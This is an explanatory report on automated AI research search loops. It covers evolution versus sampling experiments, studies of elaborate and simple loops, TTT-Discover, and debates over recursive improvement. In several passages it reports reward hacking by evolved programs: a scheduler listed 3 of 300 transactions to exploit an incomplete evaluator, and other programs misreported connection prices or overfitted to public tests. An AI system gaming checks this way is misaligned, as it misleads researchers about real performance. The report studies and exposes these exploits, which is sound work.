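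For steps with no automatic evaluator, such as choosing a research question or explaining a surprising result, researchers could ask a language model to grade the candidates. AlphaEvolve can already do this for qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. But in Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the flaws that programs exploited included unreliable answers from cheap language models. A search that relied on such grades would need a separate check on whether its best-scoring ideas were good.

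## Controlled experiments on what the search loop adds

When Google DeepMind moved from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve, it changed both the language model and the search loop, so the better results could have come from either. Forecasters need to know which contributed more, because if most of the gain comes from the model, automated search should improve roughly as fast as language models do. If most of it comes from the loop, progress depends on someone continuing to invent better loops and could stall even while models improve.

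Separating the search loop's contribution from the model's requires changing one and keeping the other fixed. In 2026 several groups did this, mostly by keeping the model fixed and comparing an elaborate search loop with a simple one or with none. Researchers had earlier studied much the same question by comparing architecture search with random designs.

### Evolution and sampling on the same token budget

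Oved and colleagues at IBM Research compared three search loops with no loop. Two of their five tasks were geometric. One was packing circles into a square, and the other was the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle to maximize the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them. The other three tasks came from computer systems: assigning language models to a shared pool of processors (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and ordering database operations so that they finish sooner (transaction scheduling).

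The loops were OpenEvolve, EvoX (which changes its own selection rule during a run) and AdaEvolve (which adjusts how widely it explores). All three used GPT-5 mini. Each loop ran 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run, for a total of 600 runs. For comparison, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples per task, giving the model only the task description.

Researchers usually give evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of candidates. This favours evolution, because an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, a nearly sixfold difference on average. A sample's prompt contains only the task, but an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. Evolutionary loops also make extra calls to retry failed edits or adjust their strategy.

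On an equal token budget, sampling gets about six times as many tries as evolution. At that budget, evolution's best score was higher by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of task and loop, and sampling was very slightly ahead in one. In the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving the score on that problem, while on the other tasks a program written from scratch is almost as good as an edited one.

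Evolution's average lead was 9 percent with equal numbers of candidates and 7 percent with equal tokens, a smaller change than the sixfold difference in token use suggests. The lead was small on most tasks in both comparisons. But Sander's circle-packing records beat the old ones by only a few percent, so even a 4 percent lead could decide whether a search sets a record.

The budget also favoured sampling. Oved and colleagues could compare the methods only up to the number of tokens their 8,000 samples used, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used. At that point, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by less than 4 percent on every task, while evolution was still improving. They therefore treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds.

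They repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded sampling's when both used the same number of tokens, given as a range across the three loops.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | not run |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | not run |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | not run | 53 to 59% |
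| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | not run | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM | under 1% | not run | 6 to 15% |

The results with Gemini contradict those with Haiku, which suggest that the task determines how much a loop helps. On the three systems tasks, the average lead was about 2 percent with GPT-5 mini and 30 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a loop will help the next model as much as it helped an earlier one.

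### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

AdaEvolve's lead on transaction scheduling was by far the largest in the study until Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs. AdaEvolve had scored five times as high as sampling, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, explains the flaw. The evaluator gives a program three workloads of 100 transactions each and scores it as 1,000,000/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the time the schedule takes. It checks that the listed transactions form a valid order, but not that every transaction is on the list. The winning program listed only one transaction from each workload, which cut *m* to 46 and gave a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, with an *m* of 227 and a score of 4,386. When only complete schedules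 counted, AdaEvolve's lead over sampling fell to 2 percent.

More runs make it more likely that a search will find an exploit like this. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once is 5 percent with one run, 14 percent with three, and 87 percent with forty. Selection then spreads the exploit, because the loop keeps choosing the programs that score best. In the worst run, more than a third of candidates had the exploit's score, so the hit rate would have looked excellent to anyone who trusted the evaluator.

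Other evaluators had similar gaps. In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the best program failed a check on how many requests it served, and some Cloudcast programs misreported the price of the connections they used. There were no exploits on circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, because their evaluators check the geometry of the answer. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found flaws in several other evaluators that earlier papers had used. On a signal-processing task, their own system scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 with a corrected one. Part of any upward trend in such scores may therefore come from undetected exploits.

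### Elaborate loops against simple ones

Independent sampling has no loop, so beating it shows only that some kind of feedback helps, not that the feedback needs to be elaborate. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system designed to need few samples, against both independent sampling and a very simple loop. In the simple loop, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. The loop favours high-scoring programs only when it picks the best one at the end.

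On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the simple loop did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had one run per problem, so luck could explain some of these results. Poor configuration is a less likely explanation, because one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

AlphaEvolve still did far better than the other methods at fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, with each touching the central sphere. It fit 593 spheres, while both simple methods fit 438 and ShinkaEvolve fit 402. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, so its lead could come from the search loop or from the number of attempts.

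Gideoni and colleagues also tested these methods on ten machine-learning competitions, with a limit of 24 hours each. This is the part of their study closest to AI research. The simple loop matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while sampling did so on only two. Feedback from earlier attempts apparently helped a lot here, but AIDE's more elaborate way of using it did not.

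Human input often mattered more than the choice of search loop. ShinkaEvolve reproduced its developers' reported circle packing in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On an inequality problem, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the systems could have reformulated the problem themselves, because the formulation was part of the evaluator.

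*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 search loops on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model calls. The baseline loop always prompts the model to improve the best program so far. The researchers added the parts of two well-known systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, to this baseline one at a time.

No loop was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. The best one picked, 20 percent of the time, a random earlier program to edit. If it were no better than the baseline, a result this good would occur by chance only 2.3 percent of the time. But Gupta and colleagues tested 30 loops. If the tests were independent and no loop had any advantage, at least one would still do this well about 50 percent of the time. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the result was far from significant.

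The full versions of OpenEvolve ranked last. Gupta and colleagues gave each loop the same number of calls, not tokens, which if anything should have helped OpenEvolve, because its prompts include extra programs. However, each loop had only five runs per pair, so the study could have missed moderate improvements. Some loops also seemed to help on particular pairs. When Gupta and colleagues started 12 loops and dropped the weakest at three checkpoints, the average score was 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for the baseline on the same budget. Matching the loop to the problem can therefore raise scores, but the gain on these tasks was only 1.4 points.

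These results make published claims about new loops hard to trust, because researchers often test a loop with one to three runs. In their earlier paper, Oved and colleagues compared three loops on Cloudcast and found that EvoX ranked last with one run but first when they took the best of 40 runs.

### What the edits change

Final scores don't show what a loop does during a run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of 100 rounds each, covering four loops, five models and 16 tasks. A language model then sorted the edits into nine types, often giving one edit several labels.

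Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that made the program more efficient or changed its basic structure had about 1.6 times the odds. The figure for libraries is the least certain, because it rests on only 104 edits and the model's labels agreed poorly with a person's only for this type. All three types draw on knowledge of programming and algorithms, which comes from the model, while the loop contributes by choosing which program the model sees.

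Much of the search was repetitive. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines added were identical to lines deleted from the same lineage, usually about five rounds earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Not all of this was waste, because restoring a line can undo a bad change. But the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to it directly.

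Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement an ordinary tuning method could provide. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure, and used 24 evaluations per program to search for better numerical settings. This improved 22 of them. Tuning matched or beat the whole run's best score for 13 of the 15 programs where they could make that comparison. In one Heilbronn run, the search ended at 0.521, but tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

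These tests covered only mathematical tasks, and tuning started from structures that the search had already found. They suggest that a loop contributes most early, when it finds a good structure, and that a method that uses much less compute could replace many of the later rounds.

In another test, the model tried to repeat 36 successful steps from the same prompts. In a typical case, it never reproduced the original program and reached about 76 percent of that program's score. Pelleriti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the gains are broadly reproducible. But a 24 percent loss is large on tasks where the leading results differ by a few percent. It suggests that many breakthroughs were lucky samples, which a search loop can save but can't reliably produce.

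### Two loops that made a larger difference

The strongest evidence for the loop comes from Tanveer (2026), which describes LEVI, a search loop designed to get good results from small models. LEVI starts by generating several programs that take different approaches, and keeps even the weak ones. It then groups candidates by features such as code length and number of loops, and stores only the best in each group so that one kind of solution can't crowd out the others. A small model makes about 90 percent of the edits. At intervals, a larger model is given the best programs from different groups and proposes something unlike any of them.

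LEVI beat the best published scores on six of seven systems tasks. It usually spent $4.50 per task, while the earlier runs used leading models and spent $15 to $30. This comparison is weak on its own because Tanveer took the other scores from published papers, and the prompts may have differed. A more convincing second experiment gave LEVI and three other loops the same small model and 750 evaluations, with three runs each. LEVI scored 67.6 on transaction scheduling, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA. On a task about scheduling jobs on cheap, interruptible cloud machines, LEVI came close to its best score within about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed over 600 to approach the same level.

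So a better loop can make up for a smaller model, at least on some tasks. But the experiment included neither independent sampling nor a loop as simple as Gupta and colleagues' baseline. OpenEvolve did worse than that baseline in their tests, so LEVI's wide margin over OpenEvolve doesn't show how much better LEVI would do than a simple loop.

Tanveer also tested LEVI with parts removed. Without the varied starting programs, its score on the cloud-machine task fell from 50.2 to 42.3, about the same as the unimproved program's. Without the larger model, LEVI got stuck at 57.2 on a load-balancing task instead of reaching 63.9, but did slightly better on transaction scheduling. The loop could therefore replace a larger model only when the task needed refinements to one kind of solution rather than a new kind.

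Most systems use a fixed rule to decide which earlier programs the model sees. AgentDiscover instead lets a coding agent look through a database of earlier attempts, run its own experiments, and decide what to try next. A separate server scores the candidates so that the agent can't alter the evaluator.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four other systems, all using Claude Opus 5, on a former programming hiring test that Anthropic had published. The aim is to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles with $25 and 960 with $100. The best of the other systems, EvoX, reached 1,098 with $118.

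Letting an agent direct the search isn't enough to guarantee a better result. CORAL, which also does this, reached 1,148 cycles, a worse result than EvoX got with a more conventional loop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to better management of the agent's memory, including regular restarts with an empty context. Each result in their main comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

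They also argue that when a model controls both the candidates and the search, a stronger model will improve both. If so, the distinction between model and loop will matter less, and automated search should follow the trend in models more closely. But they didn't test AgentDiscover with different models on the same task, so this is still a conjecture.

LEVI's results also give some reason for doubt. LEVI relied mostly on small models, while AgentDiscover used Claude Opus 4.6, yet LEVI reported a lower transfer cost on Cloudcast (578 versus 618). However, the two teams ran their tests separately, and Cloudcast is one of the tasks with an exploitable evaluator.

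### Different models in the same loop

Gupta and colleagues' data also allow the opposite comparison, of different models in the same loop. The table gives the average best score, in percent, from five runs of their simple baseline.

| Model | Calls per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn problem | Autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
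| GPT-OSS-20B | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

The average score over the three problems rises from 66 percent with the weakest model to 96 percent with GPT-OSS-20B, which made only a fifth as many calls. On the Heilbronn problem, replacing Qwen2.5-3B with the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-4B added 32 points, while keeping Qwen2.5-3B and using the best way of choosing between loops added only 11.

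This comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's importance, because the four models differ greatly in ability while the 30 loops are variations on two designs. A more varied set of loops might have produced larger differences. Calls to larger models also cost more. The largest model had half as many calls as GPT-OSS-20B, so the table doesn't show that the largest model is worse.

The model looks like a better guide to future progress than the search loop. The choice of model had a large effect on two of the three problems, while an elaborate loop usually had a small effect that varied with the task and the model. But a poor loop can prevent a better model from helping. FunSearch, which could change only one short function, did not benefit from larger models, while AlphaEvolve did. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate from the results of models tested in a simple loop with feedback, and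 treat any additional gains from better loops as uncertain.

### What small tasks with automatic scores leave out

Many of these studies used the same problems. Five used circle packing, and four used the Heilbronn problem. Their results are therefore not fully independent, and a peculiarity of one problem could affect several conclusions.

The tasks also have evaluators that take little compute, which helps sampling get more tries than search from the same compute. Suppose a search loop uses 27,000 tokens per proposal, sampling uses 5,000 per sample, and one evaluation takes as much compute as *e* thousand tokens. The same compute then allows (27 + *e*)/(5 + *e*) times as many samples as proposals. This ratio is 5.4 if evaluation takes no compute, but only 1.02 if each evaluation takes as much as a million tokens. When each evaluation is a long training run, comparing equal numbers of candidates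 is therefore fairer than comparing equal tokens.

Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI's approach is less attractive when evaluation is expensive, because replacing a leading model with a cheap one can require more evaluations. Gideoni and colleagues provide some evidence on searches limited to a few candidates. They allowed each method only 50 programs on ten optimisation problems, and both independent sampling and the simple loop beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. But these programs took little time to test, and nobody has run a comparable experiment in which each candidate requires training a large model.

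Research results are also noisier than most of these scores. A noisy evaluator may give the top score to a worse candidate by luck, which can't happen on circle packing because the same answer always gets the same score. Pelleriti and colleagues found a related problem when they rescored solutions to programming contest problems on private tests. Two of the four loops had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of the problems.

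Gideoni and colleagues used automated search for a small piece of AI research, designing a procedure that answers competition mathematics questions by calling a language model several times. They encountered noise, and the designs that looked best during the search lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on questions from a new year. A human-designed procedure, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost about 5 points and outperformed every design the search had picked.

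Rechecking the most promising designs with more repetitions fixed much of this, and independent sampling then found a design about as good as the human one. But to reduce the random error in accuracy to half a percentage point, the researchers would have had to ask each question more than 60 times, which would have cost over 20 times as much as the usual evaluation.

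## How learned systems differ from symbolic ones

Decades earlier, Lenat's AM and Eurisko also had flawed evaluators, quickly diminishing returns, and results that depended heavily on how a person set up the task. The stalls of these early programs are a serious warning to forecasters if today's systems work in much the same way, but may have little bearing on today's systems if they work differently.

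A symbolic system, such as AM or the theorem prover EQP, uses rules and representations that people wrote. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from parameters trained on data or on its own results. AlphaEvolve counts as a learned system because a language model proposes its candidates, although people wrote its search loop.

| Feature | Symbolic systems | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Hand-written rules that build or alter expressions | A neural network trained on human text and code, or on its own results |
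| Language of candidates | Usually a notation suited to one kind of problem | Mostly general programming languages and ordinary prose |
| Evaluator | Supplied by people, though Eurisko could revise part of its own | Supplied by people and usually fixed |
| Kept after a run | Results, and in Eurisko's case new rules | Results, and in some systems a retrained network |
| Breadth | Each new subject needs new hand-written material | One language model works in many fields, but game-playing networks need new training for each game |
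| Human curation | From very little (EQP) to a review every 12 hours (Eurisko) | Usually little during a run, but a lot beforehand |

### Evidence for the differences

Candidates from a language model are much better than those from hand-written mutation rules. When Eurisko altered large Lisp functions, the changes almost always produced errors. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on the Erdős problem for which AlphaEvolve had lowered an upper bound to 0.380924. They drew 25,600 independent samples, and the best lowered the bound to 0.380906 without any search loop around the model. Each sample was a program that could run its own numerical search for up to ten minutes, so the number of tries was far higher than 25,600.

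Language models also write in languages that nobody designed for the search. The same model wrote Python for mathematics, C++ for programming contests and Triton for software that runs on AI chips. Yuksekgonul and colleagues moved their system between four fields by changing the problem description, the starting point and the evaluator. Among the symbolic systems, AM depended on the close fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics, EQP could handle only equations, and Eurisko could not play Traveller until Lenat's team had entered 146 units by hand.

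Learned systems work on a broad range of problems, but only those that a computer can score, because evaluators have changed less than the other components. In one respect, Eurisko's design was more ambitious than that of most current systems, including AlphaEvolve, which can't change its evaluator. Eurisko's heuristics could change how it valued its own rules, with the harmful results that Lenat described.

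Eurisko kept more from its work than AlphaEvolve does. Some of the general rules it found for the 1981 tournament still helped in 1982. AlphaEvolve stores good programs for the problem it is working on, but a run does not change its language model.

People now intervene less during a run. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's Traveller work about a hundred times, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never stepped in while their system optimised its mathematical solutions. Much of the human work now comes earlier. For a cell biology task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues rejected any program that did badly on a second error measure. For one programming contest, they started from an AI-written program that would have placed fifth.

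### Search that trains the proposer

The main mechanical difference is that a learned system can use the results of a search to train its proposer. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017 and 2018, did this for chess, shogi and Go. Its network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win. The network starts with random parameters and sees no human games. Training repeats four steps:

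1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions, that the network rates highly, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It counts how often the search chose each move, and uses these counts to pick the move it plays.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends and records the result.
4. The network trains to predict the search's counts and the result of the game. The next games use the updated network.

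Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The search finds that the second move leads to strong positions, and explores it 560 times out of 800, compared with 200 for the first and 40 for the third. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards those proportions, which are 25, 70 and 5 percent. In similar positions the network will now favour the better move before any search, so the next search can look further ahead.

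In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. But the network doesn't learn everything the search finds. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win.

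AlphaProof applies a similar cycle to mathematics, and its network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. But if every attempt at a hard problem fails, the network has nothing to learn from. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, AlphaProof addresses this by training on easier, related problems written by a language model. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard, although it took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get nine hours for all six.

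Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, Test-Time Training to Discover (TTT-Discover), trains a language model on a single open problem. The model writes 512 candidate solutions in each of 50 rounds, most of them building on earlier ones. After each round, training adjusts a small set of added parameters. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore weights each candidate in proportion to *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is its reward and *β* controls how strongly the weights favor the best candidates. Suppose three candidates earn 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training compares them with their average, so it discourages the candidate that earned 1, ignores the one that earned 2 and encourages the one that earned 3. With *β* = 2, TTT-Discover's weights, scaled to average 1, are 0.05,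 0.35 and 2.60. It discourages candidates with weights below 1, which include the one that earned 2.

The clearest test of what training adds comes from a contest to write a fast kernel for Nvidia's H100 chip. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best kernel from each version. Every version used the same model and number of candidates.

| | Each candidate starts from scratch | Candidates build on earlier ones |
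|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trains during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier candidates made the largest difference. Training shortened the time by less than 2 percent when each candidate started from scratch, but by 42 percent when candidates built on earlier ones, which was enough to beat the best human entry of 1,371 microseconds. The training rule also mattered, since ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reuse of candidates reached only 1,986 microseconds. Each figure seems to come from one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

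Without training, both the average and the best scores stopped improving. The search loop can put better examples in a fixed proposer's prompt, but whatever the proposer infers from them is lost when the prompt changes. *CURIO* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of search and treats training the proposer and searching through a population of candidates as complementary. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a compromise that trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes for a larger one to carry out.

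Eurisko also rewrote its heuristics to improve its proposer. But a change to a rule is all or nothing, and most such changes made the program worse, so its hit rate fell until Lenat's team shortened the code. Training a network makes many tiny changes, each calculated to make good candidates more likely. Improvement is therefore much more dependable, as long as the evaluator is sound.

Training helped more on some tasks than others. On the cell-biology task, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two datasets, while OpenEvolve with the same model scored 0.70 and 0.71. On one mathematical inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record, and on a second kernel contest it did not reliably beat the best human entry.

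Two limits of TTT-Discover matter more for forecasting. It trains for one problem only, so its gains don't accumulate across problems. It also needs a score that can rise gradually. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list pass-or-fail problems and problems without automatic checks as future work, and many research decisions can't be checked automatically.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of Eurisko and AlphaGo Zero

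In a 2008 debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could improve extremely fast. He accepted that Eurisko had stalled, and he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more on average and grows rapidly if it triggers more than one. On this view, Eurisko's improvements led to too few further improvements, but a more capable program's might lead to enough.

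Hanson put more weight on knowledge. Lenat had concluded that programs like Eurisko needed to know far more about the world, and he later built Cyc, an enormous hand-written collection of common-sense facts. If ability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge, a program is unlikely to advance rapidly just by improving its own design.

Lenat's Eurisko may have stalled because it lacked knowledge, or because each improvement led, on average, to fewer than one further improvement. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well, and Lenat didn't measure how many further improvements each new heuristic led to, so we can't tell from Eurisko which is right.

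AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in October 2017. It learned Go entirely by playing itself, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple program had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that how much closer it brought general AI depended on how many such tools would be needed, and he expected the number to be large.

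Hanson's reply is stronger on the question of how much one success can show. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, and the rules determined exactly who won each one. Nobody can run millions of large training runs to learn which research decisions were good. AlphaGo Zero's fast progress is therefore good evidence about tasks that are quick to simulate and score, but weak evidence about research in general.

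Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI research, applies a similar argument to AI research. It points out that the systems that most exceeded people in a domain trained in environments that contained only that domain. Some parts of AI development, such as reducing a model's training loss, are similarly self-contained, but the essay argues that these parts aren't what limits progress. Its example of a step that is harder to automate is a small set of instruction-following training examples that unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics, and that no existing score would have led a search to find.

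The essay also cited the lack of AI discoveries as a reason for doubt, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that point outdated. Still, most of the best-supported results come from mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, so they do little to weaken the argument about closed worlds.

Language models partly support both sides of the older dispute. One general method now works on many tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than a long list of separate tools would. But the method depends on a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge.

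### New concepts and new criteria

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that even the best current systems share a basic limit with their predecessors. People supply the concepts in which these systems express solutions and the criteria for judging those solutions. The systems search using these concepts and criteria but rarely change them. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing lasting new concepts the "vocabulary gap", and the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping the "verifier gap".

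They set two conditions for a useful new concept, and both assume a limited search budget. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that a system can find within its budget. If it finds none, the length is infinite. Let *L*′(*f*) be the same length once the system has the new concept *c*, and let *L*(*c*) be the length of the concept's own definition. The first condition is that the concept saves more than it costs across a family of tasks:

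*L*(*c*) + Σ*L*′(*f*) < Σ*L*(*f*).

Suppose 20 programs of 100 lines each contain the same 30-line routine. If a system defines the routine once and calls it with a single line, the total falls from 2,000 lines to 30 + 20 × 71 = 1,450. With only one program, the total would rise from 100 lines to 101, so the routine wouldn't be worth adding as a new concept.

The second condition is that the concept brings some tasks within reach for the first time. Suppose a computer can try ten billion sequences of steps, with ten choices at each step. A 12-step solution is out of reach because there are a trillion sequences of that length. If a new concept replaces four of those steps with one, the solution shrinks to nine steps. Each step now has 11 choices, but there are only about 2.4 billion nine-step sequences, so the computer can try them all.

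Taken literally, the two conditions don't work together. If the system couldn't solve a task before, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. The first condition then holds automatically if every task becomes solvable, and fails if even one remains unsolvable. Applying the first condition only to tasks the system could solve both before and after would fix this without changing the idea.

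Learned libraries of code are the clearest counterexample to the claim about concepts. DreamCoder, a program from 2021, solves a set of programming tasks and turns recurring fragments of its solutions into functions it can use on later tasks. Stitch extracts such functions from larger collections of programs. Both can meet the two conditions. Cao and Yang acknowledge this but reply that these systems work in narrow formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks and with a human-supplied evaluator.

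AlphaZero is another case that fits poorly with Cao and Yang's claim that current models inherit their concepts from their training data, because its data came from its own games. The distinctions its network learned to make between positions didn't come from human players, though people still supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

The argument about criteria is therefore stronger than the one about concepts. A new concept may prove useful only on problems that nobody can yet state, so no existing score can identify it in advance. Cao and Yang found only a partial exception among current systems, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-modifying program that changes its evaluator along with its solutions. They acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and needs controlled experiments. One suitable experiment is to remove a new concept and see what the system can no longer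 do. Lenat did something similar when he removed equality from AM, which then never reached numbers.

### How varied are the ideas that models propose?

Cao and Yang also cite studies which found that research ideas from language models mostly recombine existing work. In the most detailed of these, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan collected 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and machine ideas by type.

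Only 12 percent of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 percent of the models' ideas. People more often replaced a faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Letting a model reason for longer widened this gap, and for one small model the share of connecting ideas rose from 50 to 71 percent.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it gave the models several papers and asked for gaps across them. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same tendency, but they tested only single responses, not agents that can read widely and revise their ideas. Connecting two fields can also produce a new concept, so the study is better evidence that the models produce a narrow range of ideas than that they can't invent new ones.

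Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that agents given shared starting papers produced coherent ideas but did not appear to expand the range of exploration much. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 preprints to judge ideas that models had derived from their preprints. They found simple automated judges unreliable, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on one model to classify another's ideas. Chen and colleagues did check their classifier against human judgements on 150 papers.

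In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. They gave agents the literature of four fields, including automated research, up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then judged how well these proposals matched papers published in 2026. Human papers rarely matched one another, and the agents' proposals reached only 18 percent of that level. The proposals matched the papers' problems far more often than their approaches.

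An original proposal would also match no human paper, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers rate 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points below the papers for presentation but 20 points below for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most of them were weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had overlooked.

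Llama 4 Scout had the most matches but received the worst ratings, so matching is a poor measure of quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had few matches, scored slightly above the human papers for soundness and well above them for presentation and contribution. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive, and none was a leading model of late 2026, so the gap may already be narrower.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether more proposals would help. They increased the number from 300 to the number of papers in the field, up to 17 times more, but the match with human ideas levelled off well below the human level. When a model keeps returning to similar ideas, extra samples add much less than the formula for independent tries predicts.

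## Forecasts built by extrapolating trends

Chan, Winter and colleagues extended a trend in time horizons to reach a tentative date of mid-2028 for AI that can handle months-long research projects. Such a forecast needs a measure of ability that has grown steadily, a value of that measure that would amount to an automated coder (a system that can do all the coding work of an AI project), and a way to extend the forecast from coding to the rest of research. Far more data is available for the first of these than for the other two.

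### How METR measures time horizons

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that applies them. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

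Turning results on these tasks into a time horizon takes three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a computer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.

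The curve has the form

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, a very gradual slope. The model's predicted chance of success is 71 percent on a one-hour task and 43 percent on an eight-hour one.

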